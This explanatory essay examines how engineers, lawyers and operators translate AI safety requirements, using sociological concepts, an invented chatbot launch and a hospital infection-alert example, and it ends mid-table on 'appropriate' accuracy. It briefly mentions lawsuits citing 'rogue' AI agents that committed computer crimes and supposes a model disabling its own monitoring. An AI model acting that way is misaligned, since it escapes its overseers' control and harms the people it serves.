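# How engineers, lawyers and operators negotiate what counts as safe AI

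## The people who decide on deployment, and the concepts used to study them

A deployment decision is a decision to release an AI system, widen its use, restrict it or withdraw it. One profession seldom makes it alone. Engineers test the system, lawyers compare it with the organisation's legal duties, managers weigh the cost of delay, and the people who will work with it every day may or may not get a say. They all use the word "safe" but can mean different things by it, even when they agree to a launch. Much of their communication is through documents. These include safety requirements, which state what a system or its users must or must not do for its use to count as safe, and the test results, ratings and forms that should show whether those requirements are met.

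Sociologists have studied this kind of cooperation for decades, mostly in settings unrelated to AI, such as a natural history museum, a fishing bay and a wartime radar laboratory. An example of an ordinary launch makes their concepts easier to follow.

### A chatbot on its way to launch

Suppose an electricity supplier wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about bills, tariffs and power cuts. The company and its figures are imaginary. Real companies divide the work differently, and in a small company one person may hold several of these jobs.

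The head of customer service writes in a two-page proposal that callers wait eleven minutes on average and that most of them want a bill explained. A worried call handler notes in the margin of the draft that some customers run oxygen machines at home, so a power cut is an emergency for them. If one of them reaches the chatbot, a person has to take over at once.

That remark is an early form of a safety requirement, and nearly everyone who handles it changes the wording. Policy staff turn it into an internal rule that the chatbot must identify vulnerable customers and offer them appropriate support. The in-house lawyer reads the rule alongside the supplier's licence and adds a notice telling customers not to rely on the chatbot in an emergency. The engineers see neither the margin note nor the licence. They get a list of specifications, and item 14 requires the system to detect at least 95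 per cent of messages about medical equipment, a measure called recall. They assemble 400 test messages and the chatbot catches 388, or 97 per cent. The contact-centre supervisor gets a user guide and a staffing plan with a new queue called "priority", and confirms that the staff have had their training.

Finally, a director receives one page with a green tick beside item 14, an overall risk rating of "medium", and a sentence on residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. The director signs it, and the chatbot is on the website on Monday. This signature is the sign-off, a named person's or body's formal approval of a deployment.

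| Who | What they receive | What they approve | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Specifications, test messages | That the system meets the specifications | Faults in the system and errors in the tests |
| In-house lawyers | Proposal, licence, description of stored data | That the company could defend the launch | The company's legal position |
| Policy staff | Public commitments, regulator's guidance | The internal rules, but not the launch | Agreement between the rules and the company's promises |
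| Operators (here, the call handlers) | User guide and staffing plan, through a supervisor | That staff are ready | Each conversation they take over |
| Managers | One-page summary with a rating | The launch | Costs, complaints and results |

Operators are the people who run, supervise or act on a system in use. They raised the worry in this case, but they have the least to approve. Nobody in the table is responsible for the oxygen customer from beginning to end, though everyone may have done their own part honestly. There is a separate dispute over which of these people should be able to stop a launch.

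### Translation

Somebody at each desk restated the requirement in their own terms. Callon (1986) built a theory of power around this activity in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*. Translation here means restating a requirement or finding in another group's terms, which can change its content and who controls it.

Callon's case is about scallops in Brittany. By the early 1970s, heavy fishing, starfish and hard winters had nearly wiped out the stock at Brest, and fishermen in nearby St Brieuc Bay feared that theirs would follow. Three marine researchers had seen a remedy in Japan, where scallop larvae anchored themselves to underwater collectors, grew in shelter from predators, and returned to the sea bed once they were large enough. The researchers wanted to try this at St Brieuc, and Callon follows their campaign through four stages, which he acknowledges can overlap.

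Callon calls the opening stage problematisation. The researchers defined everyone's problem to make themselves indispensable. The fishermen wanted an income in ten years' time, and other scientists wanted to know more about a neglected species. The researchers said that both groups first needed to know whether the local scallop, *Pecten maximus*, anchors. Their research programme became what Callon calls an obligatory passage point.

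Interessement, from the Latin for being in between, means using devices to hold allies in place and cut their ties to anyone else. The devices for the larvae were lines of fine-netted bags that kept off starfish, currents and dredges, while those for the fishermen's representatives were meetings and graphs of the falling stock.

The next step was enrolment, the bargaining by which each party takes on its role. The three researchers moved their collectors and tried different materials in them. Their scientific colleagues accepted the larvae counts as convincing, on condition that the researchers acknowledge earlier work on the subject. The fishermen's delegates agreed to everything without discussion.

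In mobilisation, a few come to represent many. About a hundred larvae were recorded as numbers, which were then turned into tables and curves. In November 1974, three men in a lecture hall at Brest could speak for all the scallops and fishermen in the bay.

When the researchers repeated the experiment, the collectors stayed empty. Only the fishermen's delegates had agreed to the plan, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged the reserve where the young scallops from the only good year were growing.

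As a matter of method, Callon describes both scallops and fishermen as parties who negotiate and betray. He grants that his way of telling the story is no more valid than others, and a reader who finds it far-fetched can still use the rest. His attention to spokesmen also applies to the chatbot. To translate, he writes, is "to express in one's own language what others say and want", and whoever does so gains a position from it. The 400 test messages stand for all customers with a machine at home, much as the hundred larvae stood for the bay. It therefore matters who wrote them. If the engineers made them up at their desks, the 97 per cent applies only to frightened customers as engineers imagine them. The supervisor likewise speaks for call handlers who may never have heard of the plan. Item 14 is an obligatory passage point too, because a worry must be expressed as recall to reach the director's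 page. An observer who has read Callon would stay on after the launch to see whether the handlers treat the priority queue as the fishermen treated the reserve.

### Boundary objects

Callon describes events from the researchers' point of view. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) objected that in most joint work several groups try to translate one another at once, and none can risk driving the others away.

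They drew on the early records of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for nearly everything. She wanted a record of Californian wildlife before settlement destroyed it. Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped to take part in real science. The university's administrators judged the museum by money and prestige. Backwoods trappers sold it skins for cash, and Alexander complained in 1911 that she could hardly get one of them to kill an animal without breaking its skull.

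These people never agreed on what the museum was for, but it worked anyway. Star and Griesemer conclude that cooperation does not need consensus, and they credit the museum's success to two things. The first was Grinnell's method of giving collectors exact instructions for labelling, preserving and note-taking, which anyone could follow without knowing evolutionary theory. The second was a stock of boundary objects. A boundary object is something that several groups use together but each interprets in its own way, such as a form, a map or a risk rating. It has to be flexible enough to suit each group's needs and stable enough that they all recognise it as the same thing. It is loosely defined in shared use, and each group makes it more specific for its own work.

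They name four kinds and do not claim that the list is complete. A repository is an indexed pile, like the museum's own collection, from which everyone takes what they need without having to agree on a purpose. The supplier's archive of test conversations would serve in the same way. An ideal type is a description vague enough to fit every setting because it does not describe any of them exactly. Their example is the idea of a species, and "vulnerable customer" would also qualify. Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had the same border around shaded ecological zones. In the launch, "billing questions from households" is such an outline, which the engineers fill with types of message and the lawyer fills with contracts. The fourth kind is the standardised form, and any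 launch has many of these.

An observer would ask each group what the rating "medium" means. To an engineer it may mean that the failure rate is under the limit, to the lawyer that the company has a record of having considered the matter, and to the director that Monday's launch can go ahead. Going by the museum example, these differences are not a defect, because the rating lets all three get on with their work. They become a problem when someone later needs information that the form has removed. Star and Griesemer count the deletion of local uncertainties among the advantages of forms, and for bird skins in drawers it no doubt is one. But if the twelve messages that the chatbot missed all named a brand of oxygen machine and never used the word "medical", the green tick would hide a local uncertainty that the director would have wanted to know about. A zoologist friend told Star and Griesemer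 that without its label "a specimen is just dead meat", and a test score is similarly of little use without a record of the test conditions.

Star and Griesemer admit that their evidence from the Berkeley museum leans towards the people in charge, because the university kept Grinnell's and Alexander's papers more carefully than anyone kept the trappers'. They also mention that groups can settle their differences by coercion or by silencing someone, but the museum was a case of successful cooperation and does little to illustrate this. Later writers have applied the term "boundary object" much more broadly and then tried to narrow it again.

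### Trading zones

A shared form lets people work side by side, but it does not explain how people who disagree about what their words mean can calculate something together, as physicists routinely do. In *Trading Zone*, part of his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, Galison divides twentieth-century physics into theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, each with their own journals and meetings. Early in the century, Lorentz, Einstein and others held incompatible ideas of what an electron's mass was, yet they all accepted the same laboratory measurements as a test of their theories. Lorentz was ready to give up his theory after seeing one set of results.

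Galison based his idea of a trading zone on anthropology. Two peoples who trade can agree on rules of exchange while attaching quite different significance to the goods, and even to the exchange itself. In a trading zone, groups with different theories and languages similarly work out limited rules for exchanging results.

His main example is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which began work on radar in late 1940 and put physicists and electrical engineers at neighbouring desks. Microwave wavelengths are about the size of ordinary electrical components, so the engineers' usual circuit theory failed. The theorist Julian Schwinger could describe the waves with Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but nobody could design equipment by solving those afresh for every bend in a pipe. So he and his colleagues worked out equivalent circuits.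 They treated each such stretch of pipe as a black box and replaced it, on paper, with a few ordinary components that would have the same effect on the currents and voltages some way off. The engineers could then use their standard methods without needing the field theory.

Influence went both ways. Schwinger later said that the radar work had taught him to organise a theory around what an experiment can probe and to set the inner details aside. He carried that habit into quantum electrodynamics after the war.

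Galison compares the result to a pidgin, a simplified language that traders improvise. Some pidgins grow into creoles, which children learn as their mother tongue, and microwave electronics developed in a similar way once students could train in it from the start. Galison insists that none of this is translation. His slogan is that laboratories are "about the coordination between action and belief, not about translation". He uses "translation" to mean a full rendering of one language into another, which no one at the laboratory attempted. Callon uses the word more loosely, allowing for omissions and changes of control, so the two accounts are compatible.

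A researcher studying the chatbot launch would look for the place where the trading happens, perhaps a Thursday meeting where "handover" has an exact meaning not used elsewhere in the company. There it means that the chatbot has stopped replying and a named person has opened the conversation. The researcher would then ask who is simplifying for whom. Galison notes that pidgins often begin when a small dominant group keeps its full language to itself and speaks a simplified version to everyone else. Engineers may be doing the same when they prepare a slide of test results for lawyers.

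The laboratory Galison studied had the urgency of war, a shared building and, by the end, 3,900 staff, while an electricity supplier has only a Thursday meeting. Lenfle and Söderlund (2018), in *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones*, extend his idea to big projects and argue that these practically require a shared working language. Because such trading zones are temporary, people may keep using the language after those who could explain it have left. If the launch team breaks up a week after the launch, the call handlers will go on saying "handover" with nobody left to tell them what it meant.

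### Interactional expertise

Someone has to do the talking in a trading zone, and it helps if they understand the subject. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, asked who should take part in technical decisions that affect the public. They began by classifying what people are able to do, using sociologists like themselves as the first example. A sociologist who sets out to study physicists has no expertise in physics, but after long acquaintance may gain interactional expertise, which is enough command of a specialty's language to discuss it with its practitioners without being able to do the work. Contributory expertise is the ability to add something to the field. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argued that a community's language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but that an individual can learn the language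 without having such a body.

Collins and Evans applied these categories to Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl reactor contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep behaved and how rainwater moved over the fells, but they had no certificates, and government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. In Collins and Evans's terms, the farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects more than the scientists did.

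Collins and Evans conclude from this that two bodies of knowledge can combine as long as one side learns to talk with the other, and that only the side that has learned can take responsibility for combining them. Neither the scientists nor the farmers had to take up the other's profession. Where a group cannot speak the other's language, someone who can should represent it; a Greenpeace scientist might have done this for the farmers. AIDS activists in the United States did something harder and learned the language of clinical trials themselves. Collins and Evans think that translating between groups takes some of a journalist's or teacher's skill as well as fluency in both languages, but they admit that this skill is notoriously hard to explain.

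In the chatbot launch, the call handlers correspond to the farmers. They know that a worried customer rarely types "medical equipment" and is more likely to write that the machine has stopped. So it matters whether anyone from engineering has spent a week listening in the contact centre. If no one has, the launch needs a go-between whose job is to carry requirements and findings from one profession to another. That person must be able to explain to the lawyer what the 97 per cent figure leaves out, and to the engineers why the rule includes the word "appropriate".

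The director may instead have what Collins and Evans call "referred expertise", which good managers of science gain by doing real work in a related field. It gives them a sense of what the work involves, even where the details are unfamiliar. A director who once ran a software project of this kind may be more suspicious of a green tick than one who came up through sales.

None of this is new fieldwork, since the sheep study was Wynne's. Collins and Evans also concede that the boundaries of their categories are blurred, so someone who bluffs fluently can remain a borderline case for years.

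### Decoupling

A company can have the form, the Thursday meeting and the go-between, and still run the launch exactly as it would have without them. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, explain why this is so common and stable. They argue that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because the law, the professions and public opinion expect them to, and that doing so brings them money and trust whether or not the procedures help with the work. They list safety departments among the units that organisations value although they make no measurable contribution.

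The expected rules, however, are too general to fit every case. A standard treatment may make little sense for a particular patient. An organisation that enforced its rules closely would only create a public record of its own inconsistencies, so it lets the work depart from the rules. Managers leave the work to professionals, inspection becomes a ceremony, and categories take the place of results. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and that schools "produce students, not learning". Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith and politely overlook discrepancies.

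Meyer and Rowan describe decoupling as useful rather than fraudulent. It lets staff use their judgement where a general rule would do damage, and it keeps the organisation's supporters satisfied. Because they argue from familiar examples, their paper offers a mechanism to look for but no estimate of how often it operates.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, staff do not follow the policy. In means–ends decoupling, they follow it exactly, but it does not produce the intended result. Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more widespread and serious of the two, as outside pressure pushes organisations to act on their own policies in fields where it is hard to tell what works. They list increasingly complicated internal structures and constant reform among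 its effects.

The supplier could have either problem. If its policy promises that a person will pick up a priority conversation within two minutes, but the night rota has no one on that queue, then practice doesn't match policy, and anyone who checks the rota can see this. The means–ends gap is harder to spot. Suppose the company carefully reviews a sample of priority conversations every month, as scheduled. The sample includes only conversations that the chatbot flagged, so the reviewers never see the customers it failed to recognise and will keep reporting that all is well.

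### Translated, distorted or lost

A safety requirement that has been through all these hands may still do its job, may do some other job, or may do none.

A safety requirement keeps its purpose in translation when what people and the system do still serves the reason someone first asked for it, however much the wording has changed. Item 14 looks nothing like a note in a margin, but it is a good translation if the test messages come from real calls and someone is awake to watch the priority queue.

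A requirement is distorted when it still governs somebody's work but serves a different or narrower end than intended. The lawyer's notice, which began with the same margin note, protects the company in a later dispute but does very little for a customer whose oxygen machine has just stopped. Alexander's trappers also distorted a requirement when they delivered specimens with skins good enough for the fur trade but broken skulls.

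It is lost when it no longer guides anyone. An engineer may drop item 14 while tidying the list for an update, or "appropriate support" may have become advice about a friendly tone by the time it reaches the people who write the chatbot's replies. Grinnell wrote that "any fact, specimen, or record left out of order is lost", and thought it might be better for a misfiled record not to exist.

These labels describe outcomes and imply nothing about motive. Faithful wording also proves little, since someone can copy "offer appropriate support" word for word into the handlers' guide without making it any clearer to the handlers what to do. Applying the labels requires knowing the purpose, and the groups may disagree about that too. The lawyer can sincerely maintain that the purpose was always to comply with the licence, in which case the notice doesn't distort it. An observer therefore has to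 say whose purpose they are using as the measure. For a safety requirement, the obvious candidate is the person it should protect. The observer can then imagine that the power fails at two in the morning and a customer types that the machine has stopped, and find out who, if anyone, reads the message.

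## What engineers, lawyers and operators each mean by safe

An engineer, a lawyer and a call handler at the electricity supplier would each apply a different test to decide whether the oxygen customer was safe. An engineer usually calls a system safe if it meets its specification, a lawyer if the company could defend its conduct, and an operator if somebody can cope when the system goes wrong. They also trust different evidence and tend to make different mistakes. A second invented example, with complete figures, shows how much their answers can differ.

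### A hospital alert

A hospital buys software that reads patients' records and alerts a nurse when it finds signs of a dangerous infection. In one month the hospital treats 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the infection. The software flags 95 per cent of infected patients (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90 per cent of uninfected patients (its specificity).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
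|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not infected | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

The nurses receive 117 alerts, of which 19, or about 16 per cent, are right. The software has met both its targets, but patients without the infection outnumber those with it by 49 to one, so even a modest error rate among them means that false alerts outnumber correct ones.

### Engineers

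The software passes because the engineers specified 95 and 90 per cent and it met both targets. In everyday engineering, "safe" often means that someone has written down the required behaviour and tests show that the system has it. This evidence is good of its kind, because another team can repeat the tests, and when one fails the engineers know where to look.

The typical engineering error is to treat a component's test result as a fact about the place where people will use it. Suppose the engineers had tested the software on 500 infected and 500 healthy patients, to have enough of each. It would have raised 475 true alerts and 50 false ones, and they could truthfully have reported that 90 per cent of its alerts were right. On the ward, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure is 16 per cent. A common summary score called AUC, for "area under the curve", doesn't show this difference.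 It measures the chance that the software ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, which stays the same however rare the illness is.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use decades of research into industrial disasters to make a general argument against this step. They write that engineers normally ask whether they built the system right (verification) and whether they built the right system (validation). Both checks compare components with a specification, and neither generally shows how the assembled system will behave once people use it.

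In system safety, the discipline they recommend, the analyst starts by listing the losses, meaning the outcomes that must not happen, such as a patient dying of an untreated infection. The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to a loss. A flagged patient whom nobody has examined for three hours is a hazard, and it can arise even when the software works perfectly, if the only nurse on duty is dealing with a cardiac arrest. The analyst then tries to redesign the work so that the hazard can't occur, or adds a control that brings the system back to normal, such as an automatic call to a doctor after thirty minutes.

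Accidents can happen in this way without any component having failed. They can also happen when a component with a good record is used in a new system. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, nobody had explained the differences to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI benchmarks for bias, alignment or safety. Benchmark scores describe a component. Responsible design needs them, but they "do not on their own establish safety".

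All their cases are failures, so they can't show how often a good component score misleads. But a few clear cases are enough to support their main claim that good component scores don't guarantee a safe system. The practical difficulty is that system safety has no single figure to compare with the benchmark score. They acknowledge that narrow technical solutions persist partly because they are easier to measure.

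Even a full analysis of hazards leaves some risk, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Singhal (2026) reports in *The Conscience Fallacy* that the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and current social values determine what is tolerable. The standard also expects designers to anticipate misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour. By this definition, the alert could count as safe while missing one infected patient a month. Engineers can estimate how often it will miss a patient, but they can't determine by testing whether that rate is tolerable.

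### Lawyers

A lawyer would ask whether the hospital took reasonable care. Under a Wisconsin jury instruction reproduced in CALI's *Negligence*, people are negligent if they act, or fail to act, in a way that a reasonable person would recognise as creating an unreasonable risk of injury. The word "recognise" makes foreseeability part of the test, so jurors should judge the hospital by what it could have expected at the time, even though they know what happened.

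The best-known account of when a risk is unreasonable comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), he had to decide who should pay for a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. Two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines, and soon afterwards it and five other barges broke loose. A tanker's propeller holed the barge, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the employee who looked after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

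The barge's owner argued for full compensation. Hand replied that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the vessel will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable when

B < P × L

Hand thought it foreseeable that someone would be careless when crews were moving barges in and out of a crowded wartime harbour throughout the short winter days. He considered it fair to require a bargee aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

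The hospital can do the same calculation. Suppose a second reviewer, who would recheck every alert that a nurse has dismissed, would cost $40,000 a year. The hospital expects the reviewer to prevent 0.5 harms a year and values preventing each one at $200,000.

B = $40,000

P × L = 0.5 × $200,000 = $100,000

The burden is smaller than the expected loss, so the hospital has a duty to its patients to provide the reviewer. That would change only if the reviewer prevented fewer than 0.2 harms a year.

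Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, adds two refinements. First, the cost of a precaution is compared with the reduction in expected loss it brings, which is why the calculation counts only the harms averted. Second, the cost must include whatever the organisation gives up to take the precaution. If the reviewer is a nurse from another ward, and her absence there does $70,000 worth of damage a year, the total cost is $110,000 and the hospital no longer has to take the precaution.

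Negligence law is less tidy than the Hand formula. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, found eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the formula during his five decades as a federal judge, none of which used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. Wright argues that courts seldom apply it and instead judge care by the rights and relationships of the people involved. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, writes that appellate judges often do explain negligence as a balance of costs and benefits, but juries are usually told only to imagine a reasonable person. The hospital's lawyer can use the formula to prepare an argument but not to predict a verdict.

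Ford's Pinto car in the 1970s lacked an $11 part that would have prevented deadly explosions. Ford argued that fitting the part to every car would cost $137 million and save society only $49.5 million, but the jury still found the company negligent. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, explains the verdict by proposing to start with individuals instead of totals, comparing the largest burden on any one person with the largest expected loss to any one person. For the Pinto, that means weighing the $11 a buyer would have paid against the buyer's risk of burning to death.

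This method can reverse the hospital's answer. Suppose the reviewer costs $40,000 a year and would avert only 0.1 harms a year, worth $20,000. Comparing those totals, the hospital may refuse to pay for the reviewer. But spread over the bills of 12,000 patients a year, the reviewer costs each patient about $3.33, while the expected loss for each of the 240 infected patients is about $83. A lawyer for an injured patient would show the jury those two numbers.

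Whichever version the court prefers, the hospital's patients still bear some risk that nobody has a duty to prevent. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* points out that even perfect use of Hand's formula leaves such risk with other people.

Common practice is a weaker defence than many managers assume. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recounts a 1932 case in which a court found a breach of duty over a tugboat without a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. Judge Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices (quoted in *Operational Agency*, 2026). For AI, where custom is only a few years old, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has suggested a different test (described in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). A system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average of everyone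 doing the task, humans and machines together. To apply this test, the hospital would have to find out how many infections its nurses missed before the software arrived.

Negligence law judges a maker's conduct, but under strict product liability a maker can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. Software makers have long argued that strict liability doesn't apply to them because they supply a service. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that in May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to accept that argument at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The suit was brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with a chatbot. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) note that the court treated the app as a product only so far as the mother's claims arose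 from defects in its design. The company later settled, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) observes that it remains unclear whether other courts will extend strict liability to language models.

The lawyer also asks the hospital about compliance, meaning whether it has done what statutes, licences and contracts require and can prove it, and about what it has told people. In October 2026 eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. An engineer who writes "safe" on a slide to mean that the tests passed may therefore have drafted a promise to the public.

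Nearly all of this depends on records of what the hospital knew, considered and told its staff. The typical legal mistake is to assume that a ward with good records is safe. Kroll and colleagues warn that a large amount of irrelevant documentation can be worse than none. A lawyer who looks only at likely claims will also overlook a patient who is harmed and never learns that there was an alert.

### Operators

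The missing bargee was an operator, and Hand paid some attention to his working conditions. "The barge must not be the bargee's prison", he wrote, and he left open whether anyone had to stay aboard at night. He added that if the bargee had been there to protest, the men who adjusted the mooring lines would probably have ignored him. So Hand blamed the bargee's absence only for the leak going unnoticed, not for the barges breaking loose.

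A nurse will call the hospital alert safe if she can tell when it is wrong and has the time and authority to do something about it. The hospital gets about four alerts a day. If each takes fifteen minutes to check, nurses spend 29 hours a month on them, including more than 24 hours on patients without the infection. That time comes out of other patients' care, a loss that the alert's sensitivity and specificity don't measure.

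Averages also hide local conditions. Fever and a fast pulse are common after surgery, so most of the 98 false alerts may occur on one surgical ward, where the nurses will soon distrust the software. At night, one nurse may cover two wards. Staff on those shifts know this, but it rarely gets into a test report because their evidence is particular cases, near misses and what colleagues say at handover.

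The most important question for an operator is who has to act when the system is wrong. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations push hard decisions down to staff, then treat a bad outcome as the staff's failure to follow procedure. If a medical chatbot recommends a medicine that is dangerous for the patient, the blame goes to the nurse who was supposed to catch the error. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. They also cite research going back to 1983 on why people make poor backups for automation, which is that they grow complacent and lose track of what is happening when they don't actively control the task.

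They find an older and better principle in factory safety. In 1915 an engineer named Hansen recommended that when safety depends on a worker's act, the machine should prevent work from continuing until the worker has done it. The hospital's software could likewise keep an alert open until someone had entered a fresh temperature reading. This would help on a quiet ward, but on a busy one nurses might learn to re-enter the last reading.

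Operators also make errors typical of their role. Each time they dismiss an alert that turns out to be false, the next one becomes easier to dismiss, and a nurse who ignores one of this software's alerts without looking will be right five times out of six. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for a similar process at NASA before the Challenger disaster, in which people came to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing had visibly gone wrong. Personal experience is also a poor guide to rare events. The software misses one infected patient a month across the hospital, so a nurse could work there for years without meeting one and sincerely report that the software never misses.

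The nurses' knowledge is relevant to the lawyer's calculation. The second reviewer sees only dismissed alerts, so cannot help the twelve patients a year whom the software never flags. Nurses may also dismiss alerts more readily once they know that someone will check, and neither the engineer's tests nor the lawyer's files show whether they will. The estimate of 0.5 harms averted assumes that they won't. If they do, the true number could fall below the 0.2 needed to justify the precaution's cost.

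### The dispute over what "AI safety" covers

Everyone at the hospital agrees that an untreated infection is the harm to prevent, but people in AI research and policy also disagree about which harms "safety" covers. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as keeping ordinary risks, including discrimination, within acceptable limits during normal use. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, mainly aimed to prevent mass casualties or enormous financial damage, so a model could meet either document's standard and fail the other's.

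Wang concludes that "AI safety" is itself a boundary object, which lets people cooperate without agreeing, as in Star and Griesemer's museum study. Wang worries more than they did about what the term's vagueness hides. For example, restrictions on selling advanced chips to China can pass as a safety measure, although a sharper rivalry with China might add to the danger. Wang would ask "safety for whom?" whenever the term appears. The essay draws on policy texts and speeches, so it shows that the meanings differ but not how negotiators handle the difference in practice.

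Those who put catastrophe first argue that society can learn from most accidents, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, so work to prevent it can't wait for evidence. The physicist Max Tegmark has said that once everyone is extinct, the other issues cease to matter. Another complaint, which Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the scoping argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, is practical: engineers find it hard to turn a demand for justice or inclusivity into a change to a model.

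The other camp, which often calls its field AI ethics, replies that AI is already causing discrimination, bad medical advice and wrongful denial of benefits. On this view, a focus on speculative disasters takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Kroll and colleagues belong to this camp. They decline to discuss risks from hypothetical future inventions because they think this distracts from how real systems fail. But some of the risks they set aside are no longer hypothetical. The state complaints against OpenAI cover "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, as well as suicide and poor tax advice. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite the company's own admissions about the rogue agents.

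Security specialists distinguish safety from security by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack, because the two need different tools. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, reveals accidental corruption. But an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so defence against attack requires a secret key. At the hospital, a faulty thermometer would be a safety problem and a forged temperature reading a security problem, although both could silence the alert. Lin and colleagues accept that one often leads to the other.

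Singhal instead calls a system safe if its risk is tolerable to society, and secure if it stays within a policy written by its owner. Developers of the most advanced models set their own danger thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards suffice, so Singhal calls what they deliver security. If a model disabled its own monitoring with no attacker involved, Lin and colleagues would call that a safety failure, while Singhal would call it a breach of security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and shifted its focus towards national security and crime.

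Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. About 5 per cent of the papers provided more than 85 per cent of the links between the two camps. But they also classified 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers as mixed, so the camps seem less separate than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests.

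Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers. Of the 2,182 they classed as safety research, 94 per cent relied on automated metrics and 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Some of that difference comes from their definitions, because they classed most work on social bias as ethics and did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, dealt with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which supporters of the catastrophic view give as the reason for the field. Most of the rest were about how models work inside, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train them to behave. A "safety evaluation" of the hospital's software could be any of these, and might not tell a manager anything about the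 patient whom the alert missed.

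## Turning legal text into engineering requirements

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A system counts as high-risk if people use it in certain sensitive areas, such as education, employment or the courts, or if it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates. Engineers can't test software for appropriateness, so somebody has to replace the word with something they can measure. This usually means interpreting the phrase, writing a requirement, picking a criterion, setting a threshold and designing a test. By the time the legal phrase has become a work ticket or a line of code, several people have made choices that the legislators left open.

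### "Appropriate" accuracy

Suppose the hospital's infection alert counts as high-risk. Its maker must then comply with Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the company's lawyer has to work out what that level should be measured against. Article 8 refers to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so the lawyer could compare the alert with rival products or with what nurses notice without software. The comparison with nurses is harder to make but closer to the rule's purpose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of building law into the behaviour of AI systems, and lists the choice between reading a rule by its text and reading it by its purpose as a design decision. If the lawyer gives the engineers only a conclusion, they won't know that it depended on this choice.

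A product manager then writes the requirement: "The software shall alert staff to infected patients early enough to treat them." This is clearer than the Act, but it omits Article 15's requirement that the system perform consistently throughout its life.

The data scientists usually set the criterion. In statistics, accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right. The hospital treats 1,000 patients a month, 20 of them infected, and a nurse needs fifteen minutes to check each alert. Three versions of the software would compare as follows.

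| Version | Infected patients missed | False alerts | Hours of checking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present cut-off | 1 | 98 | 29 | 90.1% |
| Higher cut-off | 4 | 29 | 11 | 96.7% |
| No alerts at all | 20 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |

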